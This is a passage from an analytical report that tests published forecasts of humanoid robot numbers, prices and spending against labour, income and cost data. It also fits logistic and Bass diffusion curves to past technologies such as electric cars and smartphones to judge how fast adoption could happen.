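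Citi assumes robots work three shifts a day and are twice as productive as people, so each one does the work of six people. The extra 26 million robots would replace 156 million workers. If that is 30% of manufacturing work, the world has about 520 million manufacturing workers, or 14% of everyone employed (own calculation). UN News (2026) reports that manufacturing provides 16.1% of jobs in Asia and the Pacific, where much of the world's manufacturing takes place, so Citi's implied workforce is believable.

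The result depends heavily on the assumed working pattern. If each robot worked one shift at human speed, it would replace one person, and the same 30% of tasks would need 156 million extra robots instead of 26 million. Citi's version requires adding a net 2.6 million robots a year on average, nearly five times the number factories installed in 2024 (own calculation).

Most of these robots wouldn't be humanoids. Citi thinks intelligent robotic arms are the best choice in more than 90% of manufacturing cases. If arms also did 90% of the industrial work that Bank of America assigns to humanoids, the bank's ceiling for industrial humanoids would fall from 104 million to about 10 million. Its total would barely change, because it expects nearly all humanoids to work in services or homes (own calculation).

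Hours of work also provide a check on Morgan Stanley's forecast of 930 million workplace humanoids. At 2,000 hours each, the world's 3.6 billion workers do about 7.2 trillion hours a year. If the robots worked at human speed, they would do about a quarter of that on single shifts, and slightly more than all of it if they ran almost continuously, for 8,000 hours a year (own calculation). A forecaster who expects robots to work around the clock should therefore predict fewer of them, unless robots are much slower than people or create a great deal of new work.

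### Robots, cars and phones per person

Dividing each forecast by population gives a rough comparison with products that people already own. Bank of America Institute puts current ownership at 0.2 passenger cars and 0.9 smartphones per person. The humanoid figures for 2050 use the United Nations projection of 9.6 billion people (own calculation):

| Machines | Per person |
|---|---|
| Smartphones today | 0.9 |
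| Bank of America, humanoids in 2060 | 0.3 |
| Passenger cars today | 0.2 |
| Roland Berger optimistic, 2050, ten-year life | 0.14 |
| Morgan Stanley, 2050 | 0.10 |
| Citi, humanoids in 2050 | 0.07 |
| UBS, 2050 | 0.03 |

Only Bank of America expects humanoids to become more common than cars are now. People have bought expensive machines in such numbers before, but that doesn't mean they will want humanoids as much as cars. Smartphones are a poor guide to how many robots people could want, because a phone is personal while one robot could serve a whole family.

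### What could move the ceiling

Household demand depends mostly on income. At a price of $50,000, Morgan Stanley expects 33% of US households earning more than $200,000 a year to own a humanoid, but only 3% of those earning $50,000 to $75,000. World Data Lab estimates that there are 145 million "premium" households worldwide, in which each member spends at least $130 a day, and expects 235 million by 2036. Morgan Stanley's forecast of 80 million household robots would require about a third of those 235 million households to buy one. Bank of America's forecast of 1.86 billion would require about eight robots per household (own calculation). Incomes should be higher by 2060, but most of the buyers in the bank's forecast would still have to come from households that are far from rich today.

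For employers, a robot pays for itself when

P ÷ L + M < r × w

where P is its price, L its life in years, M its yearly maintenance cost, r the number of workers it replaces and w the yearly cost of each worker. Todd assumes that maintenance costs a third of the purchase price each year. On that assumption, a $25,000 robot that lasts five years costs about $13,300 a year. If it replaces 1.5 workers at $10,000 each, the round world average that Jonas and Zhong use, it saves $15,000 a year, and the owner comes out slightly ahead. At a wage of $5,000, the robot would have to cost less than about $14,000 (own calculation, leaving out electricity, software and supervision).

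Wages differ so much between countries that applying a single replacement rate worldwide probably overstates the ceiling. In UN projections quoted by Roland Berger, the working-age population falls by 24% in China and 18% in the European Union by 2050, but rises by 13% in India and 73% in Nigeria. Much of the workforce growth will therefore be in countries where wages are low now, although those wages could rise a lot by 2060.

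Competing machines would also lower the maximum demand for humanoids. Roland Berger expects humanoids to add little in simple material handling, because wheeled vehicles already do that work flexibly. Humanoids should be more useful where one robot can load a machine during one shift and pick parts in a warehouse during the next. Citi notes that balancing on two legs uses a lot of battery power, and that more Chinese makers are putting their humanoids on wheels.

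The ceiling could be far higher if robots also do work that nobody does now because it is too dull, dangerous or expensive for people. A count of replaced workers leaves out this work. Todd thinks demand could quickly reach a billion robots a year once robots can do most physical jobs, and eventually 10 billion a year, mostly for mining, construction and factories. His cost estimate assumes that a robot lasts three years, so those sales would support 3 billion and 30 billion robots, the latter about three per person (own calculation). He assumes that the robots can replace human workers, and expects lower demand if they perform badly or if a public backlash leads to bans.

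### How fast costs would have to fall

Many of these buyers will appear only if robots become much cheaper. Engineers and economists often describe falling costs with a learning rate, the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. If the cost starts at C₀ and the learning rate is λ, then after n doublings it is

C = C₀ × (1 − λ)ⁿ

Bank of America Institute estimates that the parts of a humanoid built in China cost $35,000 in 2025 and will cost less than $17,000 by 2030. Its figures for shipments since 2024 add up to 23,000 robots by the end of 2025 and 2.9 million by the end of 2030. Cumulative shipments would therefore double about seven times, and the cost of parts would fall by about 10% with each doubling, which is the learning rate (own calculation).

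Todd gives a learning rate of about 20% for solar energy and a range of 5% to 40% for other industries, so the bank's rate is on the cautious side. The next table applies different rates to the bank's own shipments (own calculation):

| Learning rate | Parts cost in 2030 | Parts cost in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $24,500 | $20,600 |
| 10% | $16,800 | $11,800 |
| 20% | $7,400 | $3,500 |

Roland Berger expects the parts of a full-size humanoid to cost $11,000 in 2035, which is close to the 10% row. Todd uses 20% and starts from $100,000 for a complete robot, so a thousandfold increase in production would bring the cost down to about $10,000. He thinks it could eventually reach $1,000 to $2,000, because a humanoid contains about a tenth as much material as a car.

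The learning rate could be higher or lower than 10%. Bank of America expects actuators and hands to account for 70% of the parts cost by 2030. Suppliers still make these specialised parts in small numbers, so large savings should be possible. But batteries, cameras and computer chips already have huge markets elsewhere. Doubling the number of humanoids adds little to the total production of those parts, so humanoids alone won't make them much cheaper.

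At a 10% learning rate, the cost forecast doesn't depend much on the shipment forecast. If makers built only 1 million robots by 2030 instead of 2.9 million, a robot's parts would cost about $20,000, 17% more than the bank expects (own calculation). Cheap parts in 2030 would therefore be only weak evidence that the bank's forecast of robot numbers was right.

A robot's price can be far higher than the cost of its parts. Unitree sells its humanoids for about $25,000 on average, with a gross margin of roughly 60%, according to CnTechPost. The average robot therefore costs Unitree about $10,000 to make (own calculation), so competition could cut prices sharply even without further cost reductions from learning. Unitree's average includes small models, which partly explains why its costs are so far below Bank of America's estimate.

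A change in the mix of models can also hide falling costs. Morgan Stanley values China's humanoid market at $2 billion in 2026 and $15 billion in 2030, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange item. Dividing these values by the bank's shipment forecasts gives an average price of $40,000 in 2026 and $33,600 in 2030, a fall of only 16% while yearly shipments grow ninefold (own calculation). The bank expects buyers to move towards full-size robots by then, so the price of any one model could fall much faster.

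### Prices implied by the revenue forecasts

Dividing a revenue forecast by yearly sales gives the average price that the forecaster is assuming. Morgan Stanley doesn't publish yearly sales for 2050, so the table applies its original forecast of $4.7 trillion and its revised one of $7.5 trillion to the paths worked out earlier (own calculation):

| Path to a billion robots | Sold in 2050 | Average price at $4.7 trillion | Average price at $7.5 trillion |
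|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, ten-year life | 87 million | $54,000 | $86,000 |
| Logistic, five-year life | 210 million | $22,000 | $36,000 |
| Constant growth, ten-year life | 265 million | $18,000 | $28,000 |

The bank expects about 30% of the robots to be in China. If Chinese buyers paid its lowest price of $15,000 and everyone else paid its high-income price of $50,000, the average would be $39,500. The larger revenue forecast is therefore impossible at those prices if robots last ten years and the market is nearly saturated. Even if robots last only five years, about 60% of them would have to sell at the high-income price to reach that forecast (own calculation).

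The forecast may include more than robot sales. Humanoid.guide's *Morgan Stanley Sees 5 trillion USD Humanoid Market by 2050* says that the original $4.7 trillion was for hardware, and that software, data and services brought it to $5 trillion. Morgan Stanley's own summary describes the $5 trillion once as including repair and maintenance, and once as excluding them. If the $7.5 trillion includes a lot of services, the average price is lower than the table suggests.

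Roland Berger publishes both revenue and units, so its average prices need no assumptions about growth or service life (own calculation):

| Year | Baseline | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | $40,000 | $30,000 |
| 2035 | $30,000 | $25,000 |
| 2040, 2045 and 2050 | $20,000 | $20,000 |

The firm's average prices for 2035 don't fit its own price ranges, which reach $30,000 for full-size robots and $10,000 for entry-level ones. Its cost tables for the optimistic scenario imply sales of 15 million of each. Even if every robot sold at the top of its range, revenue would be $600 billion, not the $750 billion that the firm forecasts. In the baseline, an average of $30,000 is possible only if no entry-level robots are sold (own calculation).

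The average price stops falling after 2040, although cumulative production in the baseline rises more than fivefold between then and 2050. If prices kept falling by 10% with each doubling of cumulative production, the average in 2050 would be about $15,400, and revenue would be $1.5 trillion rather than $2 trillion (own calculation). Buyers might instead choose more capable robots at the same price, as they often do with computers.

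### Spending compared with world output

Jonas suggests measuring the market by the labour that robots could replace: 4 billion workers at $10,000 each, or $40 trillion a year. Maliarenko, writing for the investment news site Oninvest, describes this as roughly a third of the world's GDP, so world output is about $120 trillion. The forecasts for 2050 compare with that as follows (own calculation):

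| Yearly spending | Amount | Share of present world output |
|---|---|---|
| Roland Berger, baseline | $2 trillion | 1.7% |
| New vehicles today, by Roland Berger's estimate | $2.5 trillion | 2.1% |
| Roland Berger, optimistic | $4 trillion | 3.3% |
| Morgan Stanley, 2025 forecast | $4.7 trillion | 3.9% |
| Morgan Stanley, 2026 forecast | $7.5 trillion | 6.3% |
| Morgan Stanley, robots of every kind | $25 trillion | 21% |

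If world output doubles by 2050, which takes growth of about 2.8% a year, the forecast shares of output halve. Humanoid spending would then be 1% to 3% of output, similar to the share the world now spends on new vehicles. The $25 trillion for all robots would still be about a tenth of output, far above the share for any category of machine in the table today.

Employers will buy robots only if they cost less than the wages they save, so the $40 trillion isn't a forecast of sales. If each of Morgan Stanley's 930 million workplace robots replaced 1.5 workers earning $10,000 a year, employers would save about $14 trillion a year. Spending $4.7 trillion a year on humanoids would use a third of those savings, and spending $7.5 trillion would use more than half, before electricity and any repairs not included in the total. If each robot replaced only one worker, spending $7.5 trillion would use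 four-fifths of the savings (own calculation). Higher wages in 2050 would increase the savings, so the larger forecast depends on rising wages or on robots that each do the work of several people.

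## Fitting adoption curves to past technologies

A ceiling on robot ownership does not limit how quickly people reach it. To judge the adoption speed in a forecast, analysts compare it with how quickly an older product spread. They fit a diffusion model, an equation for how a technology spreads from its first users to its ceiling, to the older product's history. A convenient measure of speed is the takeover time, the time a technology takes to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling.

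### Three S-shaped curves

Let x be the share of the ceiling reached, so that x = N/K. The logistic curve, applied earlier to Morgan Stanley's forecast, makes growth proportional to both the share reached and the share left:

dx/dt = k × x × (1 − x)

The solution is x = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))). Growth is fastest at t₀, when x is one half. The ratio x/(1 − x) grows by a constant percentage each year. It rises from 1/9 when x is 10% to 9 when x is 90%, an 81-fold increase, so the takeover time is ln 81 ÷ k, or about 4.39/k.

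In the Gompertz model, the percentage growth rate itself shrinks by a constant proportion each year:

dx/dt = b × x × ln(1/x), with the solution x = exp(−e^(−b(t − t₀)))

Here b sets how quickly growth slows, and t₀ is again the date of fastest growth, when adoption reaches 37% of its ceiling. The takeover time is 3.08/b (own calculation). A Gompertz curve has a long upper tail, which suits products that reach their last buyers slowly.

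Frank Bass's 1969 model starts from the buyer. As Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn (2007), in *The Bass Model*, derive it, a person who hasn't yet bought the product has a chance of p + qx of buying it now. The coefficient of innovation, p, is the part of that chance that doesn't depend on other buyers. The coefficient of imitation, q, measures how much existing owners add to it. Multiplying by the share of people who haven't bought gives

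dx/dt = (p + q × x) × (1 − x)

x = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) ÷ (1 + (q/p) × e^(−(p+q)t))

Time now runs from the product's launch. First purchases peak ln(q/p) ÷ (p + q) years later, just before the product reaches half its ceiling. If q is smaller than p, sales are highest at launch and fall from then on, as they do for blockbuster films. The takeover time is (own calculation)

ln[9 × (p + 0.9q) ÷ (p + 0.1q)] ÷ (p + q)

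When p is very small, the time from 10% to 90% adoption is almost exactly 4.39/q, so the Bass curve is nearly a logistic curve with k = q.

A good fit doesn't prove that buyers imitate each other. Van den Bulte and Stremersch (2003), in *Contagion and heterogeneity in new product diffusion*, show that the same S-shape can appear without imitation. Suppose that each person has a highest acceptable price, that these prices follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and that the product gets cheaper by a constant percentage each year. Few people then start buying at first, many in the middle and few at the end. Across 28 countries, they found that the ratio q/p is higher where incomes are more unequal, which supports the price explanation, and also higher for products with competing technical standards, which supports imitation.

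The explanation matters for robots because price-driven adoption slows when prices fall more slowly. If the logarithms of people's price limits have a standard deviation of σ and the logarithm of the price falls by δ a year, the takeover time is 2.56σ/δ. With σ = 1, about two-thirds of buyers have limits within a factor of 2.7 of the median. With this spread, takeover would take 18 years if robot prices fell as fast as Bank of America expects the cost of parts to fall until 2030, and 36 years at the slower decline that a 10% learning rate gives for the early 2030s (own calculation). Rising wages or more capable robots would shorten both times.

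### Taking replacements out

The Bass model describes only first purchases. Sales figures also include replacements, so a fit that counts every sale as a new adopter will greatly overestimate the eventual number of adopters.

The simplest remedy is to fit the adoption curve to the installed base. If owners replace every machine they retire, the yearly increase in the installed base equals first purchases. If only shipment data are available, an analyst can estimate retirements from a survival curve and subtract them from shipments. After fitting the adoption curve, the analyst can use the same survival curve to estimate replacements and add them back.

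Some owners give up a product altogether. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of Bass-type models, describes a version in which a share μ of owners stops using the product each year. If p is negligible, the installed base levels off at a share 1 − μ/q of the ceiling. With q at 0.4 and a tenth of owners stopping each year, it would level off at three quarters of the ceiling (own calculation). This could matter for humanoids because many of today's buyers are only trying them out.

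### One fit, step by step

*Exponential Adoption of Battery Electric Cars* (Jung, Schröder and Timme, 2023) fits these curves to public International Energy Agency data on the number of battery electric cars in use at the start of each year from 2011 to 2022. The number reached about 11 million in 2022. Because the data count cars in use, a car that replaces a retired one does not raise the total.

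The next step is to choose a ceiling. Jung and colleagues set it at the size of the world's passenger car fleet in 2020, 1.18 billion. Lilien and colleagues also recommend setting the ceiling from outside data, because early sales contain almost no information about where growth will stop. In *The choice of Bass model coefficients to forecast diffusion for innovative products*, Massiani and Gohs (2015) estimated the ceiling for electric cars in Germany by regression and got 28,383, although the country had 48 million cars.

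Nonlinear least squares then finds the parameters that minimise

Σ [ln(observed cars) − ln(cars on the curve)]²

A computer tries values of k and t₀ for the logistic curve, or p, q and the launch date for the Bass curve, until the sum stops falling. A simpler method for the Bass model is to regress each year's first purchases on the number of owners so far and the square of that number. Langrené and colleagues report that this method tends to underestimate q.

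| | Logistic | Bass |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | k = 0.56 | p = 0.0000216, q = 0.47 |
| Half the fleet electric | 2030 | 2032 |
| Adjusted R² | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Typical error | 1.36 million cars | 0.32 million cars |
| Cars at the start of 2022 (own calculation) | 15.3 million | 12.2 million |
| Takeover time (own calculation) | 7.8 years | 9.3 years |

The last step is to look at the residuals, the gaps between the data and the curve. The logistic curve is about 4 million cars too high in 2022, which accounts for most of its typical error. Part of the problem is that using logarithms gives a 40% miss the same weight in 2011, when there were very few electric cars, as in 2022, so the curve can be far off in the year from which the forecast starts. The Bass curve does better partly because it has one more parameter to adjust.

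Even the better curve requires more cars than the world produces. Going from 10% to 90% of the fleet means adding 944 million electric cars, or about 100 million a year on the Bass curve and 120 million on the logistic. The world made 78.7 million passenger cars of every kind in 2025. At that rate, the increase would take 12 years even if every new car were electric and none were ever scrapped (own calculation). The model doesn't include production capacity or a limit on how quickly drivers replace their old cars, so an R² of 0.99 doesn't show that its forecast is feasible.

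### How fast past technologies spread

*Forecasting the Diffusion of an Innovation Prior to Launch* (Albers, 2004) gives Bass parameters for 36 data series, calculated from the year sales peaked and that year's share of cumulative sales up to then. The table uses five series for which Albers's curve explains at least three-quarters of the variation in sales up to the peak. The figures for Australian cars come from Massiani and Gohs's list of published estimates, and those for nuclear power and smartphones come from the logistic fits by Le Bihan, Lapi and Halloy. The takeover times are this report's own calculations, which treat each of Albers's periods as a year.

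| Technology | p | q, or k if logistic | Years from launch to peak | Takeover time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cars, Australia | 0.0076 | 0.09 | 25 | About 40 years |
| Dishwashers | 0.0014 | 0.21 | 24 | 21 years |
| Nuclear power, world | | 0.23 | | 19 years |
| Smartphones, world | | 0.41 | | 11 years |
| Microwave ovens | 0.0009 | 0.41 | 15 | 11 years |
| Medical ultrasound | 0.0022 | 0.44 | 12 | 10 years |
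| Oxygen steelmaking, US | 0.0005 | 0.46 | 15 | 10 years |
| CT scanners | 0.0039 | 0.75 | 7 | 6 years |

As a group, capital goods, which businesses buy to produce something else, don't spread more slowly than consumer goods. Oxygen steelmaking, which blows oxygen through molten iron, took about as long to spread as the microwave oven. The first half of each of Albers's curves is better supported than the second. His curve for American oxygen steel explains 88% of the variation in sales up to the peak but only 25% over the whole series, because the fall in sales rarely mirrors the rise.

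A meta-analysis by Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, cited by Albers, found averages of 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q. A product with those values would reach peak sales in about six years and have a takeover time of about nine and a half years (own calculation). Lilien and colleagues warn that such averages come from successful products, since few people record the sales of failures. The averages can therefore help estimate how fast humanoids might spread if they succeed, but not how likely they are to succeed.

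With q at 0.4, lowering p from 0.03 to 0.0005 delays the sales peak from year 6 to year 17 but lengthens the takeover only from 9 to 11 years (own calculation). Past technologies are therefore a better guide to how long a boom lasts than to when it begins.

Published values also vary widely for the same product. Massiani and Gohs list three estimates for hybrid cars in the United States, which give takeover times of five, six and nine years (own calculation). The studies covered different years and assumed or estimated different ceilings. After reviewing this literature and making their own estimates, Massiani and Gohs doubted that anyone could convincingly forecast electric car sales with the Bass model.

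Simply averaging p and q from several past products can produce a poor forecast, because the parameters of each fit depend on one another. Albers tests this with video recorders, which he treats as 40% like colour televisions, 30% like radios and 30% like answering machines. Averaging p and q gave a curve that fitted sales up to the peak worse than a flat line. Averaging the peak year and the steepness of the peak, then calculating p and q from those, gave a curve that explained 83% of the variation.

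Borrowed parameters also reflect how the earlier technology's price changed. In the generalised Bass model, which Lilien and colleagues describe, a fall in price speeds up adoption. If the price falls by the same percentage every year, the increase in speed is constant, and an ordinary fit includes it in p and q. Using the video recorder's parameters for robots therefore assumes that robots will get cheaper as steadily as video recorders did.

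### Borrowed parameters for automated vehicles

Duboz, Raileanu and colleagues (2025) at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had too little sales history to fit, so they had to borrow parameters. Their paper, *Scenarios for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles in Europe*, models sales up to 2050 of cars at each level of automation from Level 2 (driver assistance only) to Level 5 (full automation). They set p at 0.002 for every level and scenario, based on studies of new car technologies in Europe. Massiani and Gohs list the same value for a Danish forecast based on Norwegian electric car registrations.

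Duboz and colleagues then adjusted q until the curve passed through forecasts by other organisations, such as 8% of new cars at Level 3 in 2030. They revised the scenarios after interviewing seven experts. In the revised baseline, q is 0.335 for Levels 3 to 5, which gives a takeover time of 13 years. In the slow scenario, q is 0.26, which gives 16.5 years. The appendix gives q as 0.04 for the fast scenario, probably a misprint for 0.4, since 0.04 would mean a takeover time of 96 years and 0.4 would mean 11 years (own calculation).

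The researchers chose q to reproduce existing forecasts, so these takeover times aren't independent evidence of how fast automated vehicles will spread. The curve mainly fills in the years between those forecasts. Their ceiling is the total number of new cars registered while each level is on sale, so a driver who buys two automated cars in that time counts twice. Humanoid forecasters also have to take their parameters from other products, because humanoid sales haven't peaked and fits made before the peak are unreliable.

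### Takeover times in the robot forecasts

Two stock figures and a ceiling are enough to fix a logistic curve:

k = [ln(N₂ ÷ (K − N₂)) − ln(N₁ ÷ (K − N₁))] ÷ (t₂ − t₁)

Three stock figures at equal intervals fix the ceiling as well. Roland Berger's shipments, with a ten-year service life, give stocks of 142 million, 350 million and 660 million robots in the baseline for 2040, 2045 and 2050. For the other forecasts the ceiling is an assumption (own calculation):

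| Forecast | Ceiling | k | Takeover time |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBS, 2035–2050 | 330 million | 0.49 | 9 years |
| UBS, 2035–2050 | 600 million | 0.38 | 12 years |
| Morgan Stanley, 2035–2050 | 1.1 billion | 0.45 | 10 years |
| Morgan Stanley, 2035–2050 | 2 billion | 0.34 | 13 years |
| Bank of America, 2035–2040 | 3.2 billion | 0.49 | 9 years |
| Bank of America, 2040–2060 | 3.2 billion | 0.25 | 18 years |
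| Roland Berger baseline, 2040–2050 | 1.1 billion, from the fit | 0.23 | 19 years |
| Roland Berger optimistic, 2040–2050 | 2.9 billion, from the fit | 0.18 | 24 years |

Raising the ceiling for Morgan Stanley's forecast further makes little difference. The forecast stock grows 77-fold in fifteen years, so on any logistic curve k must be at least 0.29 and the takeover time at most about 15 years. A Gompertz curve with a ceiling of 2 billion would lengthen the takeover time to 23 years. But extended backwards, that curve implies that only about a dozen humanoids were in use in 2025, when makers shipped well over ten thousand (own calculation).

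The logistic curves, by contrast, are too high for 2025, at 150,000 to 460,000 robots. A logistic curve that passes through about 20,000 robots in 2025 and both of Morgan Stanley's figures needs a ceiling barely above 1 billion and a takeover time of less than seven years. The market would then be nearly 90% full by 2045 (own calculation). That is hard to reconcile with the bank's view that adoption will be slow until the mid-2030s. Growth is more likely to start out faster than in any of these curves and then slow, as it has for other kinds of robot.

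Bank of America's forecast is odder. It projects that the number of robots will grow tenfold from 2030 to 2035, tenfold again by 2040, and then tenfold over the next twenty years. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 3.2 billion, growth would have barely begun to slow in 2040, when the market is 9% full, but the forecast implies that k halves at that point.

A single logistic curve would fit the 2035, 2040 and 2060 figures if its ceiling were almost exactly 3 billion robots. The installed base would then reach 90% of that ceiling by 2049, and its fastest growth would be about 365 million robots a year (own calculation). Separate curves for workplaces and homes would be closer to the bank's account, in which households adopt later. But two logistic curves have six parameters in total, so they could fit the bank's few figures even if that account is wrong.

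### Which precedents fit

Smartphones, microwave ovens, medical ultrasound and oxygen steelmaking all spread in about Morgan Stanley's 10 to 13 years or slightly less. Roland Berger's 19 to 24 years is closer to the time dishwashers and nuclear power took.

However, most of the fast cases describe adoption in a single country, while the robot forecasts cover the world. Countries start at different times, so adoption takes longer worldwide than in a typical country. In Jung and colleagues' logistic fits, Norway reaches the halfway point for electric cars 11 years before Italy. If every country took ten years and their starting dates were spread evenly over ten years, the world would take nearly 13 (own calculation). Of the past technologies in the table, only smartphones spread worldwide in about a decade.

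Smartphones are also much cheaper than humanoids. Cars are the nearest match on price, and first car purchases in Australia had the longest takeover time in the table. Employers may buy faster than households, because a robot that replaces wages can pay for itself. But some capital goods appear to spread quickly partly because the data count adopters rather than units. Albers's series for checkout scanners counts shops that use them, so a shop is a full adopter as soon as it starts scanning. A forecast of a billion humanoids counts robots, so a warehouse that buys its first one would still have to buy many more to contribute its share.

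Humanoids work in buildings designed for people and charge from the ordinary electricity supply, whereas cars needed roads and filling stations. Steelmakers who switched to oxygen furnaces had a similar advantage, since they already had ore, skilled workers and customers. Humanoid buyers still have to reorganise work around the robots and show that the robots are safe near people, which could slow adoption even where the robots are cheap.

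The largest difference is the size of the industry at the start. Takeover time excludes growth before 10% of the ceiling, which for humanoids is most of the proportional growth. On Morgan Stanley's path with a ceiling of 1.1 billion, the number in use rises from about 20,000 in 2025 to 110 million around 2040. That is more than 12 doublings, averaging 14 to 15 months each (own calculation). Roland Berger's baseline reaches 10% of its ceiling about a year earlier, so its slow takeover follows even faster early growth.

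Battery electric cars doubled about every 15 months from 2011 to 2022, or roughly nine times (own calculation). They had the help of a car industry that already had factories, dealers and tens of millions of customers a year. Humanoids are doubling faster now, but they would have to average a similar pace for several years longer while their makers build the industry from almost nothing.

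## How far early fits and past forecasts have missed

Humanoid sales are still on the steep early part of the adoption curve, where data show how fast the number of robots in use is growing but not the level at which it will stop growing.

### Why early data don't reveal the ceiling

On a logistic curve, the ceiling K affects growth only through N/K, the share of it already reached, which is tiny while few people own the product. Suppose that two products each start with 20,000 in use and at first double every year. One has a ceiling of 100 million and the other a ceiling of 1 billion (own calculation):

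| Year | In use, ceiling 100 million | In use, ceiling 1 billion | Second ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 636,000 | 640,000 | 1.01 |
| 8 | 4.9 million | 5.1 million | 1.05 |
| 10 | 17 million | 20 million | 1.18 |
| 12 | 45 million | 76 million | 1.7 |
| 15 | 87 million | 396 million | 4.6 |
| 20 | 99.5 million | 955 million | 9.6 |

The curves stay within 5% of each other for eight years. Humanoid counts are less accurate than that, with estimates for the first half of 2026 ranging from 19,100 to about 41,000. Even if each yearly count had a random error of 10%, the measured growth rate would typically be off by about 14 percentage points. In this example, the ceiling slows growth by that much only once the product has reached a fifth of the ceiling (own calculation).

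The ceiling becomes much easier to estimate after the inflection point, when half the growth has already happened and yearly additions start to fall.

### Fitted ceilings are often too low

A ceiling estimated from early adoption data tends to be too low. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, found that the fitted ceiling is often close to the number of adopters in the last period observed. When they refitted the Bass model to twelve innovations as later data came in, each 10% rise in observed adoption went with an average 5% rise in the estimated ceiling and an average 10% fall in q, the coefficient of imitation.

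They then generated artificial data from a true Bass curve plus noise, so the model was correct by construction, but the estimates were still biased. Under conditions typical of marketing data, the fit could put the ceiling 20% too low and q 30% too high. That overestimate of q would make the takeover time look about 23% too short (own calculation). The bias is worse when the data are noisy, cover few periods or stop far below the ceiling, all of which are true of humanoid data. Making the model more flexible by adding parameters made the estimates drift more in six innovations.

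Raising every fitted ceiling by 20% wouldn't be a safe correction, because the estimates can drift either way as data accumulate. Bemmaor and Lee (2002), in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, showed that the estimated ceiling falls over time if adoption has a longer late tail than the Bass model allows, and rises if the tail is shorter.

### Two solar fits from 2026

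Rooftop solar is a recent example of a fitted ceiling close to the last observation. In *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics*, Callau-Boix, Toral and Colet (2026) fitted a logistic curve to home installations in Catalonia from June 2016 to May 2024. Their ceiling of 118,600 is 15% above the 102,858 residential systems used for the fit (own calculation). They describe it as only 6% above the 112,086 installations already in place, but that total includes 9,228 larger systems, mostly outside homes.

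This fit has better support than most because it includes 16 months of data after growth peaked in January 2023. Callau-Boix and colleagues consider such post-peak data essential. They give the ceiling a standard error of about 1%, but that holds only if the curve is right. Catalonia has about 8 million people, or roughly 3.2 million households at 2.5 people each, so fewer than 4% of homes would have panels at the ceiling (own calculation). In the United States, 7% of homes already have them.

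The fit also implies a takeover time of three years (own calculation), shorter than that of any technology in the previous section's table, which suggests a temporary surge. The researchers found that public perception of outside influences, which they tracked partly through searches for electricity prices, affected adoption more than regulation or economic conditions did. If worry about prices drove the boom, another price rise could start a second one after a pause. *Probabilistic feasibility space of scaling up green hydrogen supply* by Odenweller, Ueckerdt and colleagues (2022) warns that analysts can mistake such a pause for saturation.

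In *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems*, Souyris, Duan and colleagues (2026) fitted a Bass curve to 33 quarters of home solar installations in Austin, Texas, from 2004 to early 2012, and used it to predict the next five quarters. The predictions missed the actual number of new adopters by 47% on average. The researchers attribute the error to the early stage of adoption, when the data did not yet have the S-shape that the model needs. The fitted parameters put peak sales in 2028 (own calculation), about 24 years after the start, which is roughly three times the period covered by the data.

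A more detailed model cut the average error to 16%. It simulates each household's decision from the financial return on panels and the number of neighbours who have them. But its estimate of how strongly owners of expensive homes respond to financial returns more than doubled when Souyris and colleagues added two quarters of data. Nobody has comparable data on humanoid buyers, and forecasts for 2050 extend 24 years ahead rather than five quarters.

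### The missing failures

Forecasters can borrow a curve from a past technology instead of fitting one to early data, but this introduces survivorship bias. Long sales records mostly cover successes, such as smartphones and microwave ovens, so forecasters can't use them to estimate how often promising products fail.

Dean Kamen, who invented the Segway, a self-balancing electric scooter, expected to be making 10,000 a week by the end of 2002. The company had sold about 140,000 when it stopped production in 2020, equal to 14 weeks of output at the predicted rate (own calculation). A closer precedent is Pepper, a robot with a humanoid upper body on a wheeled base. In 2015 the Japanese company SoftBank sold its first consumer batch of 1,000 within a minute. Reuters reported in 2021 that SoftBank had halted production in 2020, after making about 27,000. That is more than most estimates of the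 number of humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025.

Large industrial projects can stall too. In *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap*, Odenweller and Ueckerdt followed 190 projects due to open in 2023 that would use electrolysers, machines that split water into hydrogen and oxygen with electricity. Developers had announced 4.3 GW of new capacity by 2021 but finished only 0.3 GW (7%) on time. Hardly any project that lacked a final investment decision in 2021 or 2022 opened on schedule. Failure rates have been similarly high for carbon capture, which involves complex, customised plants, but not for solar panels and wind turbines, which are highly modular.

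Humanoids partly resemble both groups. Factories can make identical robots, as they do solar panels, but each customer may need to adapt the robot and the workplace to each other. Pepper was also a standard, mass-produced machine, so modularity alone doesn't protect a product from weak demand.

### From one curve to a band

An analyst can avoid relying on a single curve by drawing the uncertain inputs at random many times and reporting the range of results. Odenweller and colleagues did this for electrolysers in four steps:

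1. They estimated a range for capacity in 2023 from announced projects. The mean, 3.5 GW worldwide, assumed that developers would complete everything under construction and 30% of the projects still at the feasibility-study stage.
2. They took a range of early growth rates from wind and solar power between 1995 and 2010. The worldwide mean was 39% a year, and the middle half of the distribution ran from 31% to 47%.
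3. They set a ceiling that rises over time with policy targets and climate scenarios, reaching 3,600 GW in 2050.
4. They drew 10,000 pairs of starting capacity and growth rate, and ran each pair through a logistic model with that moving ceiling.

The middle half of the results runs from 246 to 1,121 GW in 2040 and from 1,873 to 3,434 GW in 2050. The upper end is 4.6 times the lower in 2040 but 1.8 times in 2050 (own calculation). The range narrows because every path approaches the same demand ceiling, which the researchers didn't vary. They acknowledge that their probabilities hold only if that demand materialises.

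Around the middle of the transition, results also fall into two clusters, because a logistic curve rises quickly and most paths in a given year are near the bottom or the top. The average of these paths can therefore be one of the less likely outcomes.

The model's lowest starting capacity for 2023, the first year, was 1.02 GW, because the researchers assumed that developers would finish every project under construction on time. Odenweller and Ueckerdt later put the actual figure at about 0.92 GW. The two studies may count capacity slightly differently, but the outcome was certainly near or below the bottom of the model's range. The growth rates may also be optimistic, since they come from two of the most successful energy technologies during their years of fastest growth.

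### A band for humanoids

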